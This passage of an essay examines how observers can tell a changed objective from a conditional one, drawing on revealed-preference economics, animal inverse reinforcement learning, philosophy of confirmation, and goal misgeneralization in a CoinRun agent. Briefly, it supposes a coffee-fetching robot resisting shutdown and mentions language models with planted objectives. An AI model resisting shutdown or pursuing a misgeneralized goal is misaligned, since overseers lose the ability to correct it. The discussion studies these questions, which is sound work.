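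Other rules sound as if they involve two objectives when one is enough. Suppose a man takes the best-paid job he is offered if any job pays over £50,000, and otherwise takes the most enjoyable one. A single ordering covers this, with all the jobs above £50,000 first, ranked by pay, and then all the others, ranked by enjoyment. Now suppose a woman takes the best-paid job unless it is unbearably dull, in which case she takes the most enjoyable one. Offered office work and teaching, she takes the office work, which pays more and is tolerable, though she would enjoy teaching more. If she is also offered a very well-paid job that is unbearably dull, she takes the teaching. No single ordering of the jobs fits both choices, because office work would have to rank above teaching for the first and below it for the second.

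The count can also be much too high. Kalai and colleagues show that a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs log₂N orderings, rounded up, where N is the number of slice sizes. For a thousand sizes, that is 10 orderings. With 10,000 candidates, a voter who always picks the median one on a left-right scale would need more than 9,400. Yet the guest may just want a lot of cake without looking greedy. Kalai and colleagues agree that if we knew this, we should add greediness to the description of the slices and stop counting orderings. So a high count doesn't show that a person had many objectives, though a low count is a reason to take a claim of change seriously when we know nothing else about her.

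In another family of models, a person's several utility functions combine to produce each choice instead of taking turns. Here too, explaining more oddities can take more utility functions. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* shows that at most five functions ("reasons") are generally needed for each oddity ("mistake"), given one further assumption about how the functions combine.

### The smallest change that fits

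Economists can also limit how large a change of taste may be. They first check whether a fixed preference could explain a consumer's purchases. Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs £3 in the first year, and a smoker buys 10 packs and £20 worth of other things, for £50 in total. The next year a pack costs £2, other prices stay the same, and she buys 6 packs and £30 worth of other things, for £42. The second basket would have cost £48 in the first year, and the first basket would have cost £40 in the second, so each year she could have bought the other year's basket and had money left over. If she prefers more to less, no fixed preference explains her choices.

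How much must her taste for tobacco have fallen? She acted in the second year as if cigarettes cost more than they did. If a pack had cost *p*, the old basket would have cost 10*p* + 20 and the new one 6*p* + 30. The old basket is out of her reach if

10*p* + 20 > 6*p* + 30,

which means that *p* must be more than £2.50. Her change of taste had the same effect as a tax of just over 50p a pack.

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, developed this idea into a general method. They write a consumer's utility in period *t* as

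U = *v*(*q*) + αₜ × *q*₁,

where *q* is everything she buys, *q*₁ is the amount of tobacco in it and *v* never changes. Only αₜ, her extra taste or distaste for tobacco, can vary over time. Even this turns out to be too much freedom. Adams and colleagues prove that if the amount of tobacco is different in every period, some series of αs fits any purchases at any prices. The observer can make the imaginary price of tobacco so high that tobacco dominates every comparison. A basket with more tobacco then always costs more than one with less, so she never turned down a basket with more tobacco that she could have afforded at the imaginary prices.

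So "her taste for tobacco changed" rules out almost nothing. But Adams and colleagues looked for the series of αs with the smallest sum of squares, and if that sum is zero, as it can be, prices alone can explain the purchases. They also had a reason to choose tobacco before they ran the test, since people had been learning about the harms of smoking.

They used data for every second year from 1980 to 2000 from the UK Family Expenditure Survey, which records the spending of about 7,000 households a year. They followed people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980, and divided them into those who had left school by the minimum age and those who had stayed longer. Within each group they compared light, moderate and heavy smokers. The survey covers different households each year, so they had to assume that changes in taste and price didn't alter who smoked more than whom within a group.

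Rising incomes created another problem. A household that gets much richer every year usually could not have afforded its new basket the year before, so almost any purchases are compatible with fixed tastes. To make the test harder to pass, Adams and colleagues estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money for its previous basket.

Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over the period, but the price rise could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups without some change of taste. Among moderate smokers, tobacco's share of the budget fell from 3.6 to 0.6 percent for those with more schooling, and from 8.3 to 6.7 percent for those with less. Estimated tastes differed clearly between the two education groups for light and moderate smokers, but not for heavy smokers. When Adams and colleagues also accounted for drinking, the difference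 remained statistically clear only for moderate smokers who drank little. The tastes of people who both smoked and drank heavily hardly changed, whatever their education.

Unlike the bare claim that tastes changed, these results could have come out otherwise. All six groups share the same *v*, and Adams and colleagues measure every α against the less educated heavy smokers of 1980. A group that never smoked much will therefore have a negative α even if its tastes stayed the same, so only a change in its α over time is evidence that its tastes changed. Since the method finds the smallest change that fits the data, the real change may have been larger.

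The method also can't show whether a fundamental preference changed, because smokers' α would fall even if only their beliefs had changed. Surveys found that many more people in 1996 than in 1984 believed that smoking causes heart disease. Adams and colleagues think this may be connected with the change in tastes, but leave the question to later work. If it is, many smokers may have wanted to stay healthy all along and learned that cigarettes were a threat, as in the lottery case.

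### Subtracting what would have passed anyway

When purchases pass a test of this kind, economists can't easily tell whether the theory is good or the test is too easy. Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, deal with this by using a measure proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten:

score = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the proportion of people whose behaviour fits the theory and *a* is the proportion of all possible behaviour that would have fitted it. A theory that allows everything has an *a* of 1 and can't score above zero. A theory that allows half of all possible behaviour also scores zero if only half of the people fit it.

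Suppose we have receipts from 100 collectors who each bought either stamps or coins every year for six years. Five observers allow different numbers of changes between the two. The proportions of collectors who fit each observer's rule are invented, but the numbers of records are exact.

| Changes allowed | Records that fit, out of 64 | *a* | *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
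| At most one | 12 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| At most two | 32 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| At most three | 52 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Any number | 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each additional change improves the fit, but after the first, the observer gives up more than he gains. The observer who allows one change does best, although he fails to explain 40 of the collectors.

Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically alter our view of how well economic theory performs. One weakness is that somebody must decide what counts as possible behaviour. The table treats all 64 records as equally possible, which would be wrong if nobody had sold coins before year four. The measure also doesn't favour either change or a wider objective, because it penalises flexibility under both descriptions. An observer who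 writes a single objective with at most one date in it gets the same 0.41 as one who allows at most one change.

### Thirsty mice

Another way to limit an observer is to test his account on behaviour he didn't use to build it. Researchers who study animals have done this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. The usual methods look for one fixed reward. Some researchers have let the reward drift smoothly, as an animal tires or eats its fill, while *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models it as switching between a few distinct goals.

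Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, built a switching model called SWIRL and applied it to recordings of ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze. The maze had 127 locations, one of which supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, fitted the model to 80 percent of them, and measured the probability it gave to the mice's moves in the other 20 percent. Rewards that fit only the quirks of the first set should predict those moves badly.

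A model that switched between rewards predicted the unseen moves better than a model with one fixed reward. Ke and colleagues tried two to five rewards and found that three worked best. These were easy to interpret as getting water, going home and exploring. Predictions improved further when the switches could depend on where the mouse was and the rewards could depend on where it had just been. For example, an exploring mouse already at the water port valued leaving (1.0) more than staying (0.4), which makes sense when the port has just run dry.

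More flexibility didn't always improve the predictions. In a second dataset, where mice wandered around an empty arena, they got worse when the rewards could depend on the previous step. Ke and colleagues attributed this to how they had prepared the data, which left uneven gaps between steps. So a test on unseen behaviour can count against a more flexible account, which the collector's receipts could not do once the observer had seen them all.

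The experiment didn't compare several objectives with one wider objective, so it doesn't show that the mice had no wider one. The single reward it tested could depend only on where the mouse was and what it did next. A plausible wider objective for a thirsty animal would also depend on when it last drank. Nobody would expect a single reward that ignores the mouse's past to explain why it goes to the port at one moment and avoids it at the next. A fair comparison would test several switching rewards against a single reward that could depend on just as much of the mouse's past.

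A later switching model doesn't provide this comparison either. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to summarise what the animal has done so far and estimate which reward is operating. On the same maze data, the model's average log-probability score on unseen moves rose from −0.87 with one reward to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. If these are averages per move, as their size suggests, the model gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 0.42 with one reward, 0.52 with three and 0.59 with six. But the one-reward version again has no memory, because the network is used only to choose between rewards.

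The scores also kept rising with every reward that Sheng and colleagues added, most strikingly for a robot arm operated by people. There the score rose from −2.52 with one reward to −0.82 with six, and showed no sign of levelling off. They settled on four rewards, which they could identify as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. With five or more, the stretches of behaviour became too short to name. That is a sensible reason to stop, but it is based on what people find intelligible rather than on the test on unseen behaviour.

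One explanation may be that the network receives each action as an input when it estimates which reward was behind it. The model may therefore be assigning the agent an objective partly after the fact, even on unseen data. The observer with one ordering for each option did the same when he waited to see what she picked and then cited the ordering that put it first. Sheng and colleagues limited this in the maze by penalising rapid switches, but they set the penalty to zero for the robot.

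The model's equations do suggest a way to tell a wider objective from a series of changes. The model calculates the best behaviour for each reward as if that reward would last indefinitely, so a mouse seeking water ignores the fact that it will later want to go home. A mouse with a single objective that covered both water and home would plan for both. If two routes to the water were equally short and one passed a place it would want to visit afterwards, it would have a reason to take the other route and leave that place until later. The collector's savings gave the same kind of evidence.

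### Changes in what matters

All these rules limit how often or how much an objective may change. *A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) restricts the way it can change. In the paper's cake example, the agent's ranking of combinations of properties (sweet and healthy, then healthy, then sweet, then neither) stays fixed, and her preferences change only when different properties start to matter to her.

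We can count what this rules out. There are 75 ways to rank four kinds of cake if ties are allowed. Given the fixed ranking, the agent can have only four of them:

- If neither property matters to her, she is indifferent between all four cakes.
- If only sweetness matters, she likes the two sweet cakes equally and better than the other two.
- If only health matters, she likes the two healthy cakes equally and better than the other two.
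- If both matter, she has the full ranking.

An observer who may choose afterwards which properties mattered can therefore fit 4 of the 75 rankings, so *a* is about 0.05. If he knows beforehand which properties matter to her, he can fit only one.

The model has two restrictions that serve as axioms. The agent must be indifferent between options that share all the properties that matter to her. And if a further property starts to matter, her preference between two options that both lack it must stay the same. An observer can test part of the first restriction without knowing which properties matter to her, but he needs to know them to test it fully. If two cakes are both sweet and unhealthy and she clearly prefers one, he can't explain her preference by a shift between sweetness and health. To test the second restriction, he needs evidence that a particular property has just started to matter.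 He might put up a notice about healthy eating that contains nothing new to her, and ask her what she is thinking about as she chooses. If her preference between two unhealthy cakes then changes, that is evidence against the model.

These tests work only if the observer fixes the list of properties in advance. Any two cakes differ in some way, so if he may add "has a cherry on top" to the list after seeing her choose, he can explain any choice she makes between them.

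## What makes an objective specifiable independently of the behaviour it explains?

If an observer decides that cherries matter to someone only after she takes the cake with a cherry on top, her choice is the only evidence that they do. The philosopher Karl Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, held that a satisfactory explanation needs evidence other than the fact it explains. In his example of an explanation that lacks it, someone says the sea is rough because Neptune is angry and, when asked how he knows Neptune is angry, points at the rough sea. Popper called explanations without such evidence *ad hoc*, and thought that explanations could be more or less so.

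Popper saw that an explanation can have other testable consequences and still be inadequate. Someone could explain the rough sea by asserting that the sea is rough, these plums are juicy and all ravens are black. We can test this by tasting the plums, but the plums have nothing to do with the sea. "She wanted stamps for three years and then coins" has a similar weakness, because three years of buying stamps support the part about stamps but not the part about coins. Popper's remedy was to explain things by universal laws, which we can test anywhere and at any time. Nobody has laws like that about collectors, so his remedy is too strict here, but we can ask that a single claim about what she wanted account for many choices of different kinds.

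Popper also thought that explaining waves by Neptune's anger was nearly circular, which seems wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Bamford objected that in a circular proof each claim is evidence for the other. Here the waves are evidence for the anger, but the anger only explains the waves. A doctor can reasonably infer measles from a rash and then explain the rash by the measles. The problem with Neptune's anger is that the waves would be equally good evidence that he was overjoyed.

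An observer can get independent support for an objective in four ways:

- Somebody stated the objective before the conduct took place.
- Evidence of another kind, besides the conduct, supports it.
- It predicts conduct that the observer did not use to choose it.
- When the observer changes something that would matter under that objective, the conduct changes as it should.

### Letters written in advance

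The collector's letter from her first year ("stamps for three years, and then I shall turn to coins") would be good evidence of a conditional objective, but it is less obvious why its date matters. In the nineteenth century William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later explained that predictions seem to deserve special weight because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other ground for it, and that ground makes it more credible. He thought that a mere guess was no more credible for having been made before the evidence was seen.

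The collector has such a basis because she knows something about her own plans. If a neighbour had written the same letter as a joke, we would learn little from its date.

A correct prediction can also show that a person had grounds we didn't know about. In an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, two people produce the same list of results for 100 coin tosses. One watches the first 99 tosses, copies out the results and adds "heads" for the last. The other writes the whole list before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person much more about the last toss, because she is more likely to have a reliable method than to have guessed 99 tosses correctly, which has a 1 in 2⁹⁹ chance.

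A letter that correctly announced six years of purchases would be less impressive. If the collector buys either stamps or coins each year, only 64 records are possible, and if 64 relatives each sent a different guess, one would be right. A collector who announced a new plan every month would also announce the right one sooner or later. So we need to know what other letters there were.

Advance statements have other limits. Most people never write a letter like the collector's. She may also have been insincere, in which case the letter gives her stated objective and not her operative one. Or the letter may have caused the purchases it announced. If she told all her friends that she would turn to coins, she might buy them to avoid embarrassment, even long after losing interest.

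### Using the receipts twice

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, argues that it doesn't matter in itself when evidence was discovered. Astronomers knew about a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, but it still strongly supported the theory because he hadn't used it to build the theory. Philosophers call evidence *use-novel* for a theory if nobody used it to build that theory. A simple rule would be that only use-novel evidence can support a theory.

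That rule is too simple. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of averaging her students' test scores and getting 1121. The scores she used to reach this conclusion also prove it.

Worrall's solution is to distinguish support for one version of a theory from support for the theory itself. Suppose a creationist believes that God made the world in 4004 BC, more or less as it is now. Fossils look like a problem for this theory, so he adds that God put them in the rocks. If we already accept the theory, the fossils are an excellent reason to accept his version of it, and Worrall calls this conditional support. But the fossils give no one a reason to believe that God made the world in 4004 BC.

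The collector's receipts give the same kind of support to a conditional objective. The observer starts with "stamps up to some date, coins after it" and uses the receipts to put the date at the end of year three. If we already accept that she had an objective of this form, we can work out the date from the receipts, but we can't establish from them that she had one. The same is true of "her objective changed at some date", because the observer takes this date from the receipts too.

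Further evidence can support the underlying theory as well. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, Adams and Leverrier assumed that Newton's theory was right and calculated what unknown planet would account for the discrepancy. The path of Uranus supported only the version of Newton's theory that included this extra planet. The discovery of Neptune then supported Newton's theory itself. Similarly, we might discover that the collector rented a stamp cabinet in her first year, on a three-year lease that ends on the date the observer set for the switch. The observer didn't know about the lease when setting that date.

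The lease is a different kind of evidence from the purchases, though it may have an ordinary explanation, such as a landlord who offers only three-year leases. It's more convincing if other evidence supports it, for instance if in year one she also booked a course on coins that started in year four. Researchers can also examine a machine's internal workings, as they have done with language models in which they had planted an objective.

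Worrall thinks evidence also supports an underlying theory if it follows from the theory's basic idea with hardly any additions. Mars sometimes appears to stop and go backwards across the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add an extra circle to Mars's path to account for this. If both planets go round the Sun, as Copernicus thought, Mars appears to go backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it. A general objective can explain the collector's turn to coins in a similar way. If she wanted a record of how states present themselves and already had every stamp worth having, she had a reason to move on, and the observer doesn't need to add a clause about dates to her objective. He still has to explain why she chose coins over banknotes.

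### Penny and Annie

Even the best account of a person's conduct shouldn't fit it perfectly, because people also do things by accident or on a whim. An account that explains every accident is *overfitted* and will probably predict badly. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that fitting a theory to existing data is a problem only if the method fails to guard against overfitting.

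One safeguard is a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | the best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. Suppose the collector buys ten things a year, and that the numbers of coins among them over six years are 0, 2, 1, 9, 9 and 9. Three observers estimate the chance that any given purchase is a coin. One assumes that the chance never changed, another that it changed at the end of year three, and another that it was different every year.

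| Chances allowed | Log probability of the data | *k* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all six years | −41.6 | 1 | −42.6 |
| One up to the end of year three, one after it | −19.5 | 2 | −21.5 |
| One for each year | −18.0 | 6 | −24.0 |

The observer with six chances fits the data best, but he reads meaning into the two coins in year two, which were probably presents for a nephew. The observer with two chances gets the best score, and would still get it if we counted the date as a third adjustable number. We can't tell from his score whether her objective changed, because a conditional objective would produce the same two chances.

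Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who each propose a theory to fit the same data. Penny Predictor proposes hers after seeing only some of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all of it first. If we know both theories and can work out their scores, we should compare the scores, and it makes no difference who predicted what. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

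So when an objective correctly predicts new conduct, we learn something about the observer's method as well as about the collector. But new conduct doesn't always help us choose between explanations. "Her objective changed" and "she always planned to turn to coins" both predict coins in year five, so a year-five coin doesn't favour either. Similarly, Newton's and Einstein's theories both account for the slow shift of the equinoxes, and Worrall points out that this shift supports both and therefore drops out when we compare them.

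The most useful predictions are about situations unlike any the agent has faced. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that an agent is directed at a goal if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. For example, we might predict that a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will resist being switched off, even if nobody has tried it before, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Human well-being could be a goal in this sense, but following one particular policy could not, which also rules out the lookup objective.

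### One thing in a hundred

A calculation shows how much the observer's naming an objective beforehand can matter. Suppose everyone agrees that the collector will give up stamps at the end of year three and could turn to any of 100 things. There are three accounts of what she is doing.

On the first account, her objective will change to something the account doesn't specify, so coins have a probability of 1/100. On the second, she has a general objective, which an observer named in year two, and five of the 100 things would serve it equally well. If coins are one of the five, they have a probability of 1/5. On the third, she has a conditional objective of the form "stamps, then X", where X could be any of the 100 things.

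She turns to coins. The general objective made this 20 times as probable as the bare claim of change did, so the odds between them shift by a factor of 20 towards the general objective. "Stamps, then coins" gave coins a probability of 1. But it was one of 100 conditional objectives, and if we had no reason to prefer any of them, each had only a hundredth of our confidence in conditional objectives as a whole. The factor of 100 that "stamps, then coins" gains from fitting perfectly only makes up for this.

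Here is the result if we start with 60 percent confidence in a bare change, 10 percent in the general objective and 30 percent in some conditional objective.

| Account | Confidence before | Probability of coins | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare change | 60% | 1/100 | 21% |
| General objective named in year two | 10% | 1/5 | 69% |
| Some conditional objective, "stamps, then X" | 30% | 1/100 | 10% |

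A bare change was twice as probable as a conditional objective before she turned to coins, and it still is. The probability of "stamps, then coins" has risen from 0.3 percent to 10 percent, but all of that increase came from the 99 other conditional objectives, which are now refuted.

The general objective also loses its advantage if the observer names it only afterwards. Suppose he could have thought of 20 general objectives, each covering a different five of the 100 things. If they share the 10 percent equally, the one that covers coins starts with 0.5 percent and gives coins a probability of 1/5. As a group, the general objectives then give coins a probability of 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/100, the same as a bare change.

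These calculations use the confidence the objective deserved before she turned to coins, not the date on which he named it, and Keynes took the same view. Colin Howson made a similar argument about two theories that are equally probable at the start. One implies the evidence outright, while the other has an adjustable number that a scientist sets using the evidence. Setting the number makes the second theory's claim more specific, and that more specific claim was less probable to begin with. Naming an objective in year two is valuable because the observer can't have chosen it to fit the coins. If he can show that he had good reasons for it in year two, it doesn't matter that he didn't mention it until year five.

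A claim of change can benefit in the same way if it is more specific. Suppose the collector became close friends with a coin dealer in year three, and half of the people who do so take up coins. The claim that her friend will change what she wants then gives coins a probability of 1/2, higher than the 1/5 under the general objective. The general objective could also have been refuted if she had turned to something outside the five things it covered, such as seashells.

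### A stamp now for five coins later

The collector's choice of coins doesn't show whether her objective changed or was conditional all along, but her response to a trade offered in year two might. Suppose she already foresees in year two that she will turn to coins in year four, and a dealer offers her five coins, to be delivered in year four, for one of her stamps now.

If she has a conditional objective under which stamps and coins count equally, she loses 1 and gains 5, so she should accept. If she judges the trade by her present objective, stamps, while knowing that it will change, she loses 1 and gains nothing, so she should refuse. Both accounts fit everything she buys, but they differ on this trade.

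The trade works only if she foresees the switch. Suppose her conditional objective is to collect stamps until her album is full, and she thinks the album has a chance *p* of being full by year four. She should accept only if 5*p* > 1, so if *p* is less than 1/5 she will refuse, just as she would if she cared only about stamps.

A defender of the conditional objective might reply to a refusal that she had this objective without knowing it. But then the part about coins had no influence on anything she did before year four. If we deleted it and said that she began to want coins in year four, we would explain every choice she made in the same way. Including coins in her earlier objective therefore adds nothing to the explanation.

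He has better replies, but each commits him to a further prediction. He could say that a stamp counts for more than five coins, which also helped to explain why she never saved up for coins. In that case she should accept if the dealer offers enough coins, and we can find out how much a stamp is worth to her by raising the offer. If she would turn down ten thousand coins, the coins of year four hardly matter to her in year two. He could say that she didn't trust the dealer, but then she should accept if a bank guarantees delivery. Or he could say that she dislikes waiting, but then she should also be reluctant to pay in January for a stamp that arrives in December. If he says only that her objective ranked refusing this particular trade highest, he makes no further prediction and is back with a lookup objective.

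Her acceptance could also have more than one explanation. She may want only stamps but care about the person she will be in year four, just as a father with no interest in dinosaurs buys plastic ones for his daughter. She will then accept if a coin for her later self is worth more to her than a fifth of a stamp. We need another offer to distinguish this from a conditional objective. Suppose a hypnotist offers, free of charge, to change what she will want in year four.

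| What she wants in year two | One stamp now for five coins in year four | Hypnosis to want seashells instead of coins | Hypnosis to go on wanting stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamps until the end of year three, then coins | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Stamps, in every year | Refuses | Doesn't mind | Accepts |
| Stamps in every year, and that her later self gets what she wants | Accepts | Doesn't mind | Accepts |

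If her objective is conditional, she wants to own coins in year four, so she won't let anyone make her buy something else. If she wants stamps in every year, she regards her coming interest in coins as a misfortune and would be glad to prevent it. (The table is based on the assumption that her later self could satisfy a taste for seashells as easily as one for coins.) Real collectors don't meet such hypnotists, but a collector who expected to lose her taste for stamps, and regretted it, could pay in advance for a stamp subscription that ran through year four, much as a drinker stays out of a bar because he knows what he would want inside.

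These offers are interventions, as was setting her calendar back by a month. In each, the observer changes one thing that matters under one account but not the other, and sees whether she responds. If he thinks she turned to coins only because she had every stamp worth having, he can show her a rare stamp she has never heard of. Sometimes the change happens without him, as when governments announced tobacco taxes in advance and smokers cut down before the price rose.

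Interventions can settle more cases than the other tests because the observer can create a situation in which the accounts predict different behaviour, instead of waiting for one. But he can't offer trades to a collector who has died. Some interventions may also change what a collector wants. Someone who has never thought about coins might start to like them because a dealer keeps offering her five at a time.

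### Is the simplest account the right one?

It would be easier to just choose the simplest account that fits the behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity alone doesn't rule out the lookup objective, even though it looks so complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. People make mistakes, so such a machine has to work out both what a person wants and how she goes about getting it. The paper represents what she wants by a reward function R, and how she goes about getting it by a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. If π is her policy, a pair (*p*, R) is compatible with her conduct when

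*p*(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because *p* can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. With this planner, the collector could have wanted seashells all her life and still bought stamps and coins, because her wants have no effect on what she does. Seeing more of her behaviour wouldn't rule this out, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows her entire policy.

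Three compatible pairs are especially odd:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward. This is the lookup objective.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

A preference for simplicity does not exclude these pairs, because they are among the simplest there are. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Suppose the shortest program for the collector's policy has 1,000 lines. We can turn a program for any compatible pair into a program for her policy by adding one line that applies the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can have a program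 shorter than 999 lines. We can also turn the program for her policy into a program for the lookup pair by adding lines that give a mark of 1 to whatever the policy does and then pick the action with the highest mark. If this takes 10 lines, the program for the lookup pair has 1,010 lines, and the program for any other compatible pair can be at most 11 lines shorter.

We also can't use simplicity to determine whether the collector likes stamps or hates them. On the most sensible account, she likes stamps and plans fairly well. If we reverse the reward, and also reverse the planner so that it treats every reward as its opposite, we get a collector who hates stamps and is so perverse that she keeps buying them. This account fits her behaviour equally well and is hardly any longer, since it adds only two minus signs.

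These results depend on the programming language. If a language had a one-letter word for the sensible account, that account would be by far the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which steps like reversing a reward take only a short program. This is the same difficulty as with "green" and "grue", since the simplicity of a description depends on the words we start with.

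Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is much more complex than the odd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible account has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner has to include facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer what a person wants from her behaviour, although many have tried.

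If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the odd accounts over the sensible one. But it could be false, because the shortest program for the collector's policy may be one that states that she likes stamps and how she plans. The shortest program for the lookup pair would then contain the sensible account and a few extra lines. Even so, the lookup pair and the pair in which she hates stamps would both be nearly as simple as the sensible pair, and a difference of a few lines is only a weak reason to believe one account over another.

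Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We can't derive them from behaviour. People must already share some, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish.

The advance trade depends on such an assumption. If the collector has the conditional objective but considers only the immediate reward when she plans, she will refuse the five coins in year two because they bring her nothing that year. She will then make the same choices as someone who wants only stamps in year two and whose objective changes later. Her refusal is therefore evidence of a change only if we assume that she plans ahead. We can support this assumption by noting that she pays into a pension and books her holidays in January, although someone could reinterpret this behaviour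 too, for instance by claiming that she enjoys paying into pensions.

Specifying an objective independently therefore still requires some assumptions about the agent. But an observer who assumes that people generally plan ahead for things they care about did not choose that assumption to fit the collector's purchases, since he applies it to everyone and would have applied it to her if she had bought seashells instead.

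### Measuring the work an objective saves

Some AI safety researchers have replied that complexity can still exclude lookup objectives, if we compare the complexity of the objective with that of the conduct. Consider a program that plays chess very well. Its objective, to checkmate the opponent, takes a page to write down, including the rules of the game. Any program that plays as well will be far more complicated than that, or will have to do far more computing. On this view, a policy is directed at an objective to the degree *g* if, for every policy π′ that does at least as well by that objective,

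C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + *g*.

Here C measures complexity, U is the objective, and D measures how contrived the agent's beliefs would have to be. Suppose the objective has a complexity of 100, D is 50, and the simplest policy that does as well has a complexity of 1,150. That leaves 1,000 for *g*. A lookup objective for the same policy would have a complexity of about 1,150 by itself, because it has to contain the policy, so nothing would be left for *g*.

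In one version of the proposal, C is only the length of the shortest program. By that measure chess takes little skill, since a short program could play perfectly by searching through every possible game, given enough time. Another version, which suits chess better, adds the logarithm of the computing time, so that searching through every string of *n* bits adds about as much to C as writing down *n* bits.

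This measure excludes all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's odd accounts. If the agent wants nothing, a policy of doing nothing does as well as any other, and it is very simple. If a winning chess program's objective is to avoid winning, a program that plays at random does at least as well. But the measure gets these results by considering only objectives that the agent pursues competently. This is itself a normative assumption about how agents plan, so the proposal doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, but it does show that one such assumption is enough to exclude all three accounts.

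*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a different formal measure, adapted from a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. A researcher can apply it to one known utility function or to a class of candidates. Someone has to choose what goes into that class, and including every lookup objective would bring back the old problem.

Complexity is less help in distinguishing a conditional objective from a change of objective. If the collector just picks stamps off a tray, a policy that does so is about as simple as the objective of having stamps, so *g* is small whatever we say she wants. Suppose instead that she outbids rivals and spots forgeries, which takes real skill. The objective "stamps, then coins" is then only about 10 bits longer than "stamps". It takes about 3.3 bits to pick out one year from ten, and about 6.6 bits to pick out coins from 100 things. But saying that her objective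 changed also requires specifying when it changed and what it changed to, which takes the same 10 bits.

A general objective can do better. Once we know which five things it covers, picking out coins takes only 2.3 bits. This saves 4.3 bits, equivalent to the factor of 20 in the earlier calculation. The saving disappears if naming the five things takes more than 4.3 extra bits. "Things that governments issue" might be short enough, whereas a list of five unrelated hobbies would not be. But those hobbies would be quick to name in a language that had a short word for them, so the observer has to choose his language before he sees what she buys.

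## Can an objective be identified inside a system rather than from its behaviour?

Artificial agents are easier to study than the collector, whose mind we can't inspect to find out whether she had planned on coins all along. Researchers choose what an agent learns from, and they can copy it, put the copies in different situations and read every number inside it. They can also stop it from learning, so that it keeps following the same rule. Nobody can do this with a brain to check whether heroin changes what a user wants by changing his brain, as it may. If anyone can specify an objective independently of the behaviour it explains, it should be possible with artificial agents.

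### A coin at the end of the level

In the computer game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Every level was different, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network learned to reach the coin reliably.

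Reaching the coin and going right had required the same moves in every level the agent had played, so its behaviour fit both objectives, although an observer would naturally have named the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies as competently as before.

The agent's objective is more likely to have been "go right" throughout than to have changed from coins to the right-hand end, though its play alone might suggest a change. The network wasn't learning during the test, so the same rule produced both kinds of behaviour. The reward showed what the trainers wanted, but it was poor evidence of what the agent would pursue. The objective "the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise the end" also fits the behaviour, but we can delete the part about the coin without changing any prediction.

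A closer alternative to "go right" was that the agent may have been heading for the wall, since the coin had always been next to one. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent whose objective was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

The network had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come and helped to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest for positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, even though the trainers rewarded getting the coin. The actor, meanwhile, had learned to go right. Inferring the agent's objective from the critic seems reasonable because the critic estimates value, but it would have led to the wrong prediction about what the agent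 did when the wall was permeable.

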